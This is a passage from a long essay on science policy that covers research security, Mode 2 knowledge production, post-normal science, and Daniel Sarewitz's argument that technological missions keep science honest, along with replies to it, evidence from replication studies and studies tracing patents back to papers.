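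In the OECD's figures, however, the share of member countries' government research budgets aimed at a specific goal, such as health, defence or energy, fell from 68.0 percent in 2024 to 66.4 percent in 2025. But the OECD classifies money that passes through general research councils as advancing knowledge, so a council's grant for quantum computing may not count toward that share.

Another new term is research security, which means protecting research from theft, foreign interference and undisclosed conflicts of interest. The government's rule in the late Cold War was fairly liberal. A directive that Reagan signed in 1985 said that basic research should stay open as far as possible, and that the government should classify whatever it needed to keep secret. Officials came to think this rule was not enough for China, whose scientists, unlike most Soviet ones, worked in American laboratories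 and shared American grants. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, under which it prosecuted a number of academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding and seldom for spying. It dropped several cases, including one against Gang Chen of MIT, and ended the programme in 2022.

Congress then included research security rules in the CHIPS and Science Act. Researchers who belong to what the law calls malign foreign talent recruitment programmes cannot receive federal research awards. Universities must train their staff in security and report to the Foundation gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from China and a few other countries. The Foundation also has a research security office. Under the 2026 request, that office would lose 26 percent of its budget, the smallest percentage cut among the research divisions losing money, while the office for international cooperation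 would lose 80 percent, the largest.

These rules also have drawbacks. Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had collaborated with scientists in China with those who had collaborated elsewhere. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating ties to China in 2018, the first group's work declined relative to the second's, though the pandemic also disrupted collaboration with China. In a survey of about 1,300 professors of Chinese descent at American universities, many said fear was leading them to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants, though those who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer. If even some of these professors leave, the policy weakens the premise that the gains stay at home, which depends partly on foreign-born scientists staying. American authors still write more papers with colleagues in China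 than with colleagues in any other country.

### Leadership in every field

Much of the competitiveness argument assumes that the United States can lead in everything. In 1960 it accounted for 69 percent of the world's research and development spending, according to ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026). By 2023 its share was below 30 percent. However well a country with that share spends its money, most discoveries will be made elsewhere. In November 2026 an interview in Issues in Science and Technology called on policymakers to be honest about whether global leadership in all scientific domains is feasible. ITIF (2026), which favours more government support for competitiveness, also found that American companies outspent Chinese ones on research in eight of nine advanced sectors in 2014, relative to the size of each economy. By 2024 they had lost the lead in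 four of the nine.

Caroline Wagner, who teaches public policy at Ohio State University, replies that the country should defend its capacity to do science rather than its ranking. That capacity depends on universities, federal laboratories, graduate training and a culture of open inquiry. In 1993 a National Academies committee proposed a similar standard, that the country be among the leaders in every major field and clearly ahead in only some. Scientists who are among the leaders in their field can understand a discovery made in Shanghai and use it quickly.

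This reply answers the objection about feasibility but somewhat weakens the competitiveness argument. Being among the leaders is a less exciting goal than beating China, and it requires open contact with Chinese scientists, which research security makes harder. But this goal gives Congress a better reason to pay for fields that are on nobody's list, because a country that has stopped training specialists in a subject cannot quickly use what others discover in it.

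## Mode 2 and post-normal science

Senators Mansfield and Mikulski tried to change what scientists worked on, but they left other scientists to judge the quality of the work. In the early 1990s, two groups of scholars questioned that arrangement too. They argued that the way knowledge was made had changed, and that many important problems now reached beyond any one discipline, so specialists in a single field could no longer judge the results alone. One group described a new way of organising research, which it called Mode 2. The other proposed post-normal science, a new way of reviewing research when the facts are uncertain and the stakes are high.

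### Mode 1 and Mode 2

In *The New Production of Knowledge* (1994), Gibbons, Limoges and colleagues called research Mode 1 when an academic community sets the problems, works on them within its discipline and judges the results. In Mode 2, people from several disciplines and institutions work together on a problem that somebody needs to solve.

Some algae make shellfish poisonous. A Mode 1 biologist might study how one species produces its toxin and publish the findings for other biologists. Now imagine that a university, a health agency, an instrument company and a fishing cooperative set out to forecast toxic blooms in one bay, so that the agency knows when to stop the harvest. Their project would have the five attributes of Mode 2:

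- Context of application: the need for a forecast shapes the research from the start. The group does not wait for a finished theory of algae and then apply it.
- Transdisciplinarity: the method combines ocean currents, toxin chemistry and the fishers' own records, so it belongs to no single discipline. People learn it mainly by taking part.
- Organisational diversity: the members come from different kinds of institution, and the group breaks up once the forecast works. Some of them may move on to algae in a reservoir, with new partners.
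- Social accountability and reflexivity: a false alarm costs the fishers income and a missed bloom makes diners ill, so the group has to weigh both while it designs the forecast.
- Quality control: biologists still check the model, but other people ask whether the forecast arrives in time, what it costs and whether the fishers will trust it.

Gibbons and his co-authors thought Mode 2 had grown out of the success of Mode 1. Universities had trained more researchers than they could employ, and many of the graduates had gone to companies, government laboratories, think tanks and consultancies. Demand for specialist knowledge had grown too, and computers and cheap travel let scattered groups work together. Many of these graduates could also judge university research, which would mean that academic scientists could no longer justify self-government by saying that nobody else was competent to assess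 their work.

The book presented Mode 2 as an addition to Mode 1 and did not judge whether the change was good or bad.

### Socially robust knowledge

Five years later Michael Gibbons, the book's first author, called for what the book had described. His *Nature* paper, *Science's new social contract with society*, argued that the old contract had asked scientists only to produce "reliable" knowledge, which other specialists could replicate and agree on, and to report their findings. The new contract would also require knowledge to be "socially robust", meaning that it holds outside the laboratory as well as inside, that a wider group including lay people has helped to test it, and that people are less likely to dispute it because they took part. Lubchenco's contract had left scientists to decide which public needs were urgent, whereas Gibbons wanted the public involved while the research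 was under way.

He suggested that every research proposal might include a plan for identifying the people the work could affect. He hoped scientists would learn to hold themselves to account rather than simply face more outside checks, which he thought could make them defensive. In *Engagement with the Community*, Gibbons (2005) later told an audience at an Australian university that the future of university autonomy depended on producing socially robust knowledge. Gibbons was offering the public a part in the research, whereas Bush had offered it eventual benefits.

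His main example was genetically modified crops. He wrote that specialists might have reliable knowledge of the crops' effects on health, but that this knowledge would not be socially robust until the group judging it took into account the concerns of a much wider public.

Gibbons used "robust" to mean both reliable and accepted, without distinguishing the two. A farmer who points out that a crop behaves differently on a farm than in a trial plot makes the knowledge more reliable. But consulting people about a claim may lead them to accept it without making it any more likely to be true. His second example, the Superconducting Super Collider, involves only acceptance. He cited the view that it lost its funding because physicists had failed to persuade politicians and other scientists of its wider benefits. But its opponents had mostly accepted the physics and objected to the cost.

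Gibbons also wrote that socially robust knowledge was "superior" to reliable knowledge, because people had tested it in more settings. That claim is hard to reconcile with the neutrality of the 1994 book. The sociologist Rip objects that the idea is older than the Mode 2 literature, and that scientists and others have long produced robust findings by arguing over them. He thus holds that dispute can strengthen a finding, while Gibbons expected people to dispute robust knowledge less.

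### Whether research changed

The Mode 2 books offered little evidence for their claims, which others had to test. *'Mode 2' Revisited* (Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons, 2003) described the 1994 book and its sequel as reflective essays rather than empirical studies.

Some researchers used the institutions listed on scientific papers to count how many papers came from universities, hospitals, companies and government laboratories. *The Place of Universities in the System of Knowledge Production* (Godin and Gingras, 2000) found that research was spreading to more kinds of institution, but that universities remained at the centre and the growth elsewhere was strongly linked to them. *The Production of Knowledge in Canada* (Godin, Dore and Larivière, 2002) reported that all the Canadian sectors were increasingly working with each other.

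The two findings are compatible because a joint paper counts for every institution named on it. Suppose universities write 80 of 100 papers and other institutions write the remaining 20 alone. If those other institutions then co-author 20 of the universities' papers, their share doubles to 40 percent while the universities' share stays at 80 percent.

These studies support the claim that research takes place in more kinds of institution. They count against the stronger prediction that universities would lose their leading place, although the 1994 book called universities a major player. They cannot test the whole theory, because Gibbons and his co-authors expected much Mode 2 knowledge to travel with the people who produced it and never appear in a journal. If they were right, counting journal papers, the easiest method, cannot show whether Mode 2 is growing.

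In *Re-thinking new knowledge production*, Hessels and van Lente (2008) reviewed the literature and compared Mode 2 with seven other accounts of how science was changing. They thought Mode 2 identified important trends but had severe conceptual problems, and recommended testing its five attributes separately. The attributes need not occur together. For example, a company's engineers and chemists may work on a practical problem for years without anyone outside the company judging the results. Hessels and van Lente (2010) still found no fully convincing evidence that science was increasingly taking on all five attributes. By then other publications had cited the 1994 book nearly 1,900 times.

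Later research suggests that not all the pressures on scientists favour Mode 2. Governments asked for it but often still rewarded Mode 1. *Changing struggles for relevance in eight fields of natural science* (Hessels, van Lente and colleagues, 2011) found that pressure to publish could counteract pressure to be useful among Dutch researchers, and that fields differed a good deal. A biologist who spends a year helping dairy farmers may have fewer papers to show at her next evaluation. Britain's national research assessments created a similar conflict. According to Nowotny and colleagues, the assessors worked by discipline, so universities had to split up interdisciplinary research.

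Wehling, another sociologist, concludes from Monika Kurath's work on nanotechnology policy that Mode 2 is a useful guide to what to look for. He thinks researchers still have to establish case by case how far outsiders influence knowledge, and he doubts that there is a general shift from reliable to socially robust knowledge.

### An older way of working

Another objection is that Mode 2 came first. The Swedish policy scholar Olle Edqvist argued in 2003 that research had normally been spread across many kinds of institution, and that academic science was more recent. The encyclopedia article *Mode 2* cites the philosopher Steve Fuller's example of Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes, which the state, industry and universities funded together from the 1910s. American history fits this view fairly well. Industry did far more research than universities before the war, and the wartime radar project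 brought university physicists together with soldiers and manufacturers to solve a practical problem.

If Edqvist is right, scientists who defend the autonomy they had in the decades after 1945 are defending a historical exception. But the older cases lack the attribute that matters most to the social contract, a public role in judging research. The people who lived near a radar laboratory, for example, had no say in judging its work. Such a role could still be new, though the claim that the public now has one is also among the claims with the least evidence.

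Henry Etzkowitz and Loet Leydesdorff agreed that Mode 2 was old, and in 2000 they proposed a rival account, the "triple helix" of university, industry and government. Each keeps its main job but takes on some of the others' work. Universities start companies, companies train researchers, and government agencies invest in new firms. The technology transfer offices that spread after the Bayh-Dole Act are an example. In the triple helix, universities become more important as sources of new industries, which fits the counts of papers better than claims that they are declining. But the account leaves out the public, so it does little to answer Gibbons's question of how citizens should take part.

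Neither theory settles who should benefit from closer ties between science and society. The blog essay *Mode 2 and its discontents* cites the race between a public project and Craig Venter's company to sequence the human genome. Defenders of the public project thought society would gain most if the results stayed in the public domain, while people who trust markets would look for better routes from research to profit. Both groups could claim to be bringing science closer to society. Nowotny and her co-authors accepted that their neglect of power was among the most serious weaknesses of their books.

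### Trans-science

The second theory has a precursor in the work of Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In 1972 he used the word "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether very low doses of radiation cause mutations. If the harm is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate in mice by about half a percent. Weinberg reported that an experiment would need about 8 billion mice to detect this increase with 95 percent confidence. The number is so large because halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of animals needed to detect it.

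He also included questions of value, such as which sciences deserve the most money. He thought scientists had a duty to make clear where science stopped, and that the public had a right to join the debate beyond that point.

### The two axes of post-normal science

*Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) treats Weinberg's problems as different from ordinary applied science only in scale or feasibility. That is true of his mouse example but not of his questions about value. The paper is about problems where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The name "post-normal" refers to "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for routine puzzle-solving within an accepted theory.

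They drew a diagram with uncertainty on the horizontal axis and decision stakes on the vertical axis. Uncertainty runs from small measurement errors, through doubt about which methods to rely on, to ignorance about basic parts of the problem. The decision stakes are all the costs, benefits and values that depend on the outcome. The axes have no units. Two curves divide the diagram into three zones, and a problem that is high on either axis falls in the outermost zone.

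| Zone | Uncertainty | Stakes | Who judges the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied science | Standard methods can handle it | A simple, agreed purpose | Specialists and users |
| Professional consultancy | Needs expert judgement | A client's more complicated purposes | Specialists and the client |
| Post-normal science | Close to ignorance | Conflicting purposes | Everyone with a stake |

Testing a water sample for a known chemical is applied science. Assessing the safety of a whole chemical plant is professional consultancy, because two competent engineers may reach different conclusions, as two doctors may. Most basic research involves low systems uncertainty and low decision stakes, though Funtowicz and Ravetz place Galileo's astronomy at the high end of both because it threatened religious doctrine.

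In the outermost zone, Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the issue to help check the quality of the science, as referees do for a journal article. These people might bring "extended facts", such as anecdotes, informal surveys and unpublished official information. For instance, a regulator who measures a pollutant's monthly average may miss short peaks that do most of the damage. Somebody who lives beside the factory may know when the peaks occur.

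The diagram has a practical weakness. A problem's position on it determines who gets a say, and people with different interests will place the same problem differently. A company may call its product's safety a matter for applied science, while campaigners insist that it is post-normal.

### Three problems on the diagram

Funtowicz and Ravetz's clearest case was sea-level rise, which they put high on both axes. In 1993 every step from emissions to climate to flooding was very uncertain, but cities had to plan decades ahead and some people might have to move. Scientists have since narrowed several of these uncertainties, but the conflict over who should move and who should pay remains. A specialist reviewer asks whether a flood model is sound, while an extended peer community would also ask whether the plan still makes sense if the forecast is wrong and whether the model matches what residents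 have seen in their streets.

The problem of lead in petrol began in the outermost zone and moved inwards. Scientists had no conclusive evidence on how much harm low exposure did, and the companies that sold the additive had different interests from parents in cities. Reviewers had to make a value judgement about whether to treat the product as safe until proven dangerous or dangerous until proven safe. Governments eventually agreed, without waiting for proof, that the danger was unacceptable. Measuring the lead in people's blood afterwards was ordinary applied science, and the level fell sharply.

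With AIDS in the 1980s and early 1990s, the stakes were extreme but the uncertainty was mixed, since researchers knew how to run a drug trial but not which drugs would work. Patients objected to trials in which some of them received a placebo. American activists learned the science, won seats on committees that planned the trials, and changed how researchers ran them, pressing for a wider range of patients to be admitted. Researchers had good reason to listen, because patients who shared their pills or secretly took other drugs spoiled the results. When trials showed that early treatment with the drug AZT was disappointing, some activists who had demanded faster access began asking for larger trials.

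### Objections to widening peer review

Mode 2 and post-normal science are easy to confuse because both bring outsiders into research. A university and three companies that develop a battery together are working in Mode 2, even if nothing about the battery is in dispute. An oceanographer working alone in a traditional department is doing Mode 1 research, but if a government will use her estimate to decide which villages to defend from the sea, Funtowicz and Ravetz would want the villagers to help review it. The evidence against a general shift to Mode 2 therefore does not count against post-normal science, which faces other objections.

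Critics of wider review can object that lay people lack theoretical knowledge and have interests of their own. Funtowicz and Ravetz answered that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases they do not notice. They cited Lyme disease, where residents of a Connecticut town first noticed a pattern of vague symptoms. But it took specialists to trace the disease to ticks and then to a bacterium, so the example shows that lay people can notice what experts have missed, not that they can judge an explanation. It is also a success chosen in hindsight, and many suspected disease clusters turn out to have no common cause.

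A harder objection is that wider review may confuse what is true with what people want. A remedy's popularity, for example, is no evidence that it works. Funtowicz and Ravetz exposed themselves to this objection by suggesting that complementary medicine could be a "type-case" for post-normal science, partly because patients' preferences count for more in health. They also wrote that they did not contest specialists' expertise in its accepted areas, which suggests a sensible division of labour. Patients can judge which outcomes matter and which side effects are tolerable, and can report what happened to them, while specialists judge whether the drug caused it. Funtowicz and Ravetz did not fully adopt this division, because they held that facts and values could not realistically be separated in such disputes. Reviewers can still try to mark which parts of a conclusion depend on facts and which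 on values.

Some participants will also argue in bad faith. Funtowicz and Ravetz admitted that some campaigners treat scientists as paid advocates and ignore evidence that weakens their case, but replied that science has always contained such people and has kept up its standards through a shared commitment to integrity. A temporary group of residents, companies and officials may have no such commitment. Companies with a product to defend are stakeholders too, and they usually have the most money. Makers of leaded petrol paid for much of the early research on its safety. Wider review can help balance that influence only if poorer participants can afford to take part. Funtowicz and Ravetz noted that most had no regular funding and little training.

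Finally, consultation takes time, and by their own definition post-normal decisions are urgent. Funtowicz notes in a short guide to the theory that a journal republished their article in 2020 with a foreword on COVID-19. Officials who had a few days to decide whether to close schools could hardly have assembled an extended peer community first. Parents and teachers could have helped review the decision a few weeks later, when officials had to choose how to reopen. The best answer to this objection is that many measures work only if the public cooperates, so a government that skips consultation may later lose the time it saved.

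Funding agencies have mostly widened review only modestly. According to Nowotny and her co-authors, Britain's research councils and assessment panels included representatives of research users by 2003. The National Science Foundation began asking reviewers in 1997 to consider a proposal's broader impacts as well as its intellectual merit, though most reviewers are still scientists. Patients have a more direct role in the American military's cancer research, where they help judge proposals.

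## Sarewitz's argument that science needs technological missions

Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, argues that scientists do better work when somebody outside science gives them a problem to solve. He supports this with the story of the patients who help judge proposals for the American military's cancer research, a role they won in the early 1990s. Gibbons, Funtowicz and Ravetz had wanted a wider group of people to review research, but Sarewitz puts more weight on whether anyone can use the research to make something that works.

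He had spent four years on science policy in Congress, partly as a consultant to the House science committee. Sarewitz (1996), in *Frontiers of Illusion*, attacked five beliefs that he called myths:

- infinite benefit: more science and technology always brings more public good
- unfettered research: any line of research is as likely as another to benefit society
- accountability: peer review and replication are enough to control science
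- authoritativeness: scientific findings can settle political disputes
- the endless frontier: new knowledge has nothing to do with its moral and practical consequences.

Sarewitz complained that problems such as inadequate health care and economic inequality had grown worse while science advanced quickly, and he wanted research agendas to come from "the needs and goals of society". In *Science Policy in Its Social Context*, Sarewitz, Foladori and colleagues also found a persistent gap between promise and performance for each of the usual reasons for funding science, which are to create wealth, solve particular problems and inform decisions.

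Sarewitz (2016), in *Saving Science*, added a more serious charge. He argued that much published science is wrong as well as useless, and that scientists' freedom from outside demands is a cause of both failings. His reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. The great technologies of the postwar decades came mostly from research that the Defense Department steered towards its own needs.
2. A technology that works shows that the science behind it is sound.
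3. Academic scientists whose work never faces that test answer mainly to each other, through publications, citations and grants.
4. Those rewards favour new and striking results over true or useful ones.

Sarewitz concludes that science loses direction when left to itself, and that a public that wants science to improve people's lives should tie it to problems and to the people who will use the results. Under the social contract for science, autonomy was supposed to lead to benefits, but Sarewitz thinks it is the reason so many of them have not materialized.

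### The Pentagon as a customer

Sarewitz's history gives as much weight to the military's purchases of technology as to its funding of research. An early digital computer cost about $500,000, took up as much space as a small bus and had no commercial use, so only the military would buy one. Early jet engines needed an overhaul about every hundred hours, and the Air Force and Navy paid for decades of improvements. Military orders kept the new semiconductor companies in business in the 1950s. When computer science lagged behind military needs, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) built up the field by funding work at MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and elsewhere. By Sarewitz's count, 11 of the 13 areas of technology essential to the iPhone, including the microprocessor, GPS and the Internet, go back to vital military investments.

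That count shows that the military paid for something important in each of the 11 histories, but not how closely it steered the work or how much others contributed. GPS fits his argument well because the armed services specified and built it. But Intel designed its first commercial microprocessor for a Japanese calculator company, and J. C. R. Licklider, who started ARPA's computing programme, picked a few strong groups and gave them a good deal of freedom.

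The New Atlantis, which published the essay, printed seven letters in reply, along with Sarewitz's answer, under the title *Must Science Be Useful?* Michael Merrifield, who headed the physics and astronomy school at the University of Nottingham, pointed out that he had read the essay on the World Wide Web, which came out of a particle physics laboratory. His wireless connection used methods that Australian radio astronomers had developed to process faint signals from space. Sarewitz replied that the Web's inventors had been solving the practical problem of how physicists could share information, and that radio astronomy began with research at Bell Labs on noise in overseas telephone calls.

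Both men are right about their examples, but the history goes back further. The Bell engineers were using radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz had first produced in the 1880s to test a theory, with no use in mind. Such examples can't settle whether science or technology comes first, because the answer depends on where the story starts, as it did for Project Hindsight and its rival TRACES.

Sarewitz also cited the chemist George Whitesides, who said that purely curiosity-driven science had produced only one or two transforming breakthroughs in about a century, quantum mechanics and perhaps genomics. Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, replied in *Does science need to be saved?* (2017) that this list omits antibiotics, plate tectonics, nuclear fission and monoclonal antibodies, among others. Sarewitz responded only to the antibiotics example, noting that Alexander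 Fleming was studying resistance to infection when he discovered penicillin.

Budget data only partly support the premise. Fieldhouse and Mertens found a lasting gain in productivity from non-defence research but little sign of one from defence research, which counts against an argument that relies heavily on the Pentagon. But most of the extra non-defence money went to NASA, which also had a mission. The history and the budget data suggest that a rich customer with a clear purpose can bring forward technologies that no market would yet support, but they do not show that undirected research contributed little.

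### The Army's breast cancer programme

Sarewitz's main medical example began with Fran Visco, a Philadelphia trial lawyer who learned in 1987 that she had breast cancer. She became the first president of the National Breast Cancer Coalition, which met with researchers in February 1992 and worked out that $300 million in new money could be put to good use. Because of a quirk in the federal budget, most of the money had to go through the Defense Department. In November 1992 Congress gave the Army $210 million for a peer-reviewed breast cancer programme.

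The original plan was for the Army to pass most of the money to the National Cancer Institute. The Institute's director, Samuel Broder, told Visco that priorities came from the research community and were difficult to influence. Major General Richard Travis, who directed the Army's research and development, promised the patients a say in the programme. They helped plan it and choose projects, and eventually helped review the scientific merit of proposals.

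In its first round of grants, in 1993–94, the programme funded Dennis Slamon's work on a drug that targets a particular kind of breast tumour. Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had turned the project down several times because most experts thought targeted drugs would not work. Sarewitz writes that the Army's grants "led directly" to Herceptin, one of the most important breast cancer drugs of recent decades. Slamon had doubted that lay people could contribute meaningfully to peer review, but he came to credit them with the programme's openness to unpopular ideas.

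*Response to New Atlantis piece about "Saving Science (from itself)"* (2016), a post on the Raj laboratory's blog, calls this account "blatantly deceptive". According to a timeline from Genentech, the drug's maker, researchers had many of the key results well before 1993, and a clinical trial began in 1992. The Army's money may have helped Slamon finish the work, but it could not have started it. The post overstates its case by calling Herceptin Sarewitz's only example of military success in biomedicine, since he also credits the Army programme with funding palbociclib, a breast cancer drug approved in 2015.

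Both drugs also depended on research not aimed at breast cancer. Herceptin is a monoclonal antibody, one of the breakthroughs on Curry's list. Georges Köhler and César Milstein learned how to make these antibodies in 1975, while studying how the immune system produces so many different kinds. Palbociclib blocks enzymes that control cell division, a process that biologists worked out largely in yeast and sea urchins. The Army backed applications of this knowledge that NIH had passed over, which is a good argument for having more than one source of funds. Project Hindsight's director had reached the same conclusion in the 1960s.

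After 20 years Visco was disappointed. Her coalition had helped bring $2 billion to the programme, and she thought the main beneficiaries were scientists who built their careers "around one gene or one protein" and rushed from one fashionable topic to the next. She said the programme was better than what NIH was doing, "but it's not better enough". Sarewitz argues that it fell short because the Army could choose grants but lacked the money and control to coordinate everyone else involved in producing a treatment, the way the Pentagon had coordinated the development of weapons.

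Sarewitz may be right, but his explanation makes the argument hard to test, because he can attribute any mission's success to steering and any failure to too little of it. A simpler explanation is that preventing or curing breast cancer is harder than improving a jet engine. Engineers in the 1950s knew roughly how to improve an engine and could measure the result on a test stand. Nobody in 1992 knew how to prevent or cure most breast cancer, and control over suppliers would not have provided that knowledge.

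Visco's coalition then tried to manage research directly. In 2010 it began bringing scientists together, eventually about thirty, to develop a preventive vaccine, and it set 2020 as the deadline for ending breast cancer. No vaccine had been approved by then. Sarewitz had written in 2016 that whether the vaccine would succeed was "the wrong question", which is odd given his view that research should be judged by its results.

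### Whether technology keeps science honest

Much of the essay depends on the claim that technology tests science. If physicists had badly misunderstood how electrons move through silicon, transistors would not work. Sarewitz contrasts this with research on Alzheimer's disease in mice, which don't naturally get it. Researchers have bred more than 100 strains with symptoms resembling the disease and tested drugs on them. Susan Fitzpatrick, a neuroscientist who ran a foundation that funds brain research, told him that such drugs treat whatever the researchers did to the mouse, and that people don't get the disease that way.

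In 2012 scientists reported that the drug bexarotene cleared plaque from mouse brains. Others failed to reproduce the finding, but by 2016 about 500 papers had cited the report. A scientist can cite a false result for years without noticing, but an engineer who relies on one finds out when the device fails. In the earlier example of the grant-holder tempted to cheat, engineers who need the result to be true would raise *p*, the chance that someone catches bad work.

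This part of the argument is persuasive, and Curry accepted that no test is better than a product or treatment that works. But a device can work even when its designer's theory is wrong. In 1824 Sadi Carnot correctly worked out a limit on the efficiency of steam engines while treating heat as a fluid. A medicine is also harder to judge than a light switch, because some patients recover without it and others die despite it. Testing it takes a large trial, and the researchers running it can be biased too. Sarewitz himself notes that experts still disagree about mammograms after 40 years of research.

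Physics and medicine also differ in what they study. Sarewitz quotes Alvin Weinberg, who coined the term "trans-science", as saying that every hydrogen atom is the same as every other. Medicine studies patients, who differ from one another. The uniform behavior of electrons may therefore explain both why semiconductor physics is reliable and why it has produced good technology. In that case, working technology would indicate that a science is reliable but would not make it reliable.

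Physics without applications can help distinguish between these explanations. No product depends on gravitational waves, and Sarewitz counts their detection among the magnificent results of curiosity. The physicists searching for them had a few colleagues secretly add a false signal to the data to test whether everyone else would handle it properly. In 2014 another group announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe. Within a year, a comparison with satellite data showed that dust in our own galaxy could explain them, so physicists found the error without needing a technological application.

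Lee Smolin and some other physicists have argued that fashion and careers shape parts of fundamental theory, such as string theory, much as Sarewitz says they shape biomedicine. But they complain that no current experiment can test the ideas, not that the work yields no products. Promised products can also create fashions. Robert Stallard, a doctoral student in engineering, recalled in his letter that physics laboratories, including his own, had switched to graphene, a form of carbon, "for promise of grants and glory". Much of the excitement about graphene was about what companies might one day make from it.

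These cases suggest that science drifts when it lacks a test that scientists cannot easily bend. Technology or a good experiment can provide one.

### What the failed replications show

Sarewitz cites a long list of failures as evidence of drift. The table lists several of the best known, separating results that other scientists could not reproduce from treatments that failed in people.

| Research | Outcome | What failed |
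| --- | --- | --- |
| "Landmark" studies that a biotechnology company checked | 6 of 53 held up | The original result |
| More than 100 potential drugs for a motor neurone disease, retested in mice | No earlier positive finding held up | The original result |
| Treatments for inflammation, in nearly 150 clinical trials | None succeeded | The step from mice to people |
| Alzheimer's compounds in trials, 2002–2012 | 1 of 244 approved | The step to an effective treatment |
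| Psychology experiments | 39 of 100 held up | The original result |

The landmark studies were mostly about cancer, so in every row but the last the researchers hoped to treat a disease. If practical goals were enough to make science reliable, these fields should do better than psychology in the table, but they do not. The comparison is rough, because the company chose studies it cared about while the psychologists drew theirs from a few leading journals. Still, it is evidence against a simple version of the argument.

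Sarewitz can reply that biomedical science is "failing the truth-test of technology", and that its failures are visible because drug companies and regulators apply that test. Other fields might be just as bad without anyone noticing. He can also say that NIH's practical goal is only a general one, because scientists choose most of the projects. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the failures do not support him much either, since one field could have a worse record than another only because its results are tested and the other's are not. Better evidence would come from comparing similar research with and without a demanding user.

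Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories and Venkatesh Narayanamurti of Harvard suggested in their letter that young fields studying difficult things always make many mistakes, as chemists did before they gave up phlogiston, an imaginary substance thought to escape from burning things. A hypothetical example shows how many mistakes difficulty alone can cause. Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, detect a true effect 80 percent of the time, mistake a false one for true 5 percent of the time, and publish only positive results.

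- In an easier field, 200 of the ideas are true. The scientists publish 160 true results and 40 false ones, so 80 percent of their published results are true.
- In a harder field, 10 of the ideas are true. They publish 8 true results and about 50 false ones, so only 14 percent are true.

Scientists in the two fields are equally careful and honest, but the harder field has a replication record almost as bad as 6 out of 53. So a low replication rate does not by itself show that careerism or a lack of purpose has corrupted a field, but it does show that scientists in the harder field should demand stronger evidence. If they cut the false positive rate to 0.1 percent, which would require larger experiments, they would publish about one false result for every eight true ones.

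Sarewitz answered that quality problems are now so widespread that they look like symptoms of old age rather than youth. The rewards he describes help explain why scientists have been slow to raise their standards. He cites a study that found words such as "innovative" and "novel" nearly nine times as often in biomedical papers from 2014 as in those from 1974. But Gerald Barnett, who writes about research management, argued in another letter that universities need less of it. Sarewitz partly agreed, saying that administrators' obsession with counting grants and citations does harm whether scientists are following their curiosity or solving problems.

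The Alzheimer's figure of 1 in 244 is also out of date. American regulators approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, two antibodies that clear plaque from the brain and slow the disease. Scientists first tried attacking plaque through the immune system in mice. The benefit is small and the drugs can cause bleeding or swelling in the brain, so Fitzpatrick's doubts are still reasonable, but research on mice has been more productive than the figure suggests.

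### What a mission throws away

Jeff Marqusee, who ran environmental research for the Defense Department, explained to Sarewitz how to manage science. He let researchers decide how to do their work but regularly asked whether it still served the department's needs. One scientist was looking for biological signs that could warn of harm to a protected species from military activity before its numbers fell sharply. Marqusee ended the project because he saw that it would produce many correlations without showing a base manager what was causing the decline. He admitted that it might have led to something useful by accident.

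Kenneth Silber, a writer, described in his letter how a company nearly lost rapamycin, a drug that prevents the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. In the 1960s a Canadian expedition collected soil on Easter Island to find out why the islanders did not get tetanus. The samples went to a drug company, where Suren Sehgal found that bacteria in them made an antifungal compound. The compound also suppressed the immune system, which made it unsuitable for the company's purpose. When the company closed his laboratory in 1983, the compound was due to be destroyed. Sehgal kept some in his freezer and went back to it four years later.

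The case doesn't quite support the argument for research driven by pure curiosity, since the company was looking for drugs. But it shows that people who judge research by its original purpose can discard something valuable. Tsao and Narayanamurti made a related point by quoting Merton, who noted that geneticists study fruit flies because they are convenient for answering questions about heredity, not out of interest in the flies themselves. A manager who asked how each experiment would help patients might have stopped the fruit fly research early.

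Brooke Struck, a policy analyst, warned that users such as companies and governments often want "what sells rather than necessarily what works", so giving them control could replace one distortion with another. Sarewitz agreed that research needs to balance rigour and relevance.

Sarewitz has more difficulty with the question of who should set the missions. In *Social Change and Science Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he had argued that opposition to technologies such as nuclear power may reflect a rational wish for more democratic control. But his most successful examples of missions came from the Cold War military, which he says the needs of national defence protected from both the market and politics. The Pentagon was accountable to the user because it used the technology itself. The public would have to choose civilian missions through politics, and the Pentagon's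 record is little evidence of how well that would work.

### Tracing patents back to papers

Two studies published in 2017 tested the practical value of research without relying on famous examples. Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat linked NIH grants to the papers they produced, and then to the patents that cited those papers. Far more grants produced papers that other people's patents cited than produced patents of their own. Basic research was about as likely as applied research to be cited in a patent. If undirected science drifted away from practical use, basic research should have been cited less often.

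Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the distance between science and invention more widely. A paper that a patent cites is one step away from it, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. Most papers that had been cited at least once were connected to a later patent, usually through other papers. Mathematics papers tend to be far from patents and computer science papers close to them. The papers that patents cite directly tend to have more influence on other scientists than other papers do, which fits Sarewitz's view that contact with technology is associated with good science.

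These results count against the claim that curiosity-driven research is mostly useless, but they have limits. A patent may cite a paper that the inventor never needed, and a chain of several citations can connect papers with little in common. Most new treatments for poor communities, or better ways of caring for people with dementia, will never be patented. The studies also cannot show what scientists would have discovered if someone had steered them. NIH is a mission agency, so even its basic grants mostly fund research that might matter to health. Its record may be the best evidence for a loose kind of mission, in which an agency sets a broad purpose and scientists choose how to pursue it.

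### A separate bargain for each kind of research

Heather Douglas, the philosopher who called the social contract a useful myth, proposed in April 2026 that the government stop dividing research into basic and applied. Her article "A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model," in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes six kinds of research, each with its own funding and test of success.

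| Kind of research | Who sets the direction | How to choose or judge it |
| --- | --- | --- |
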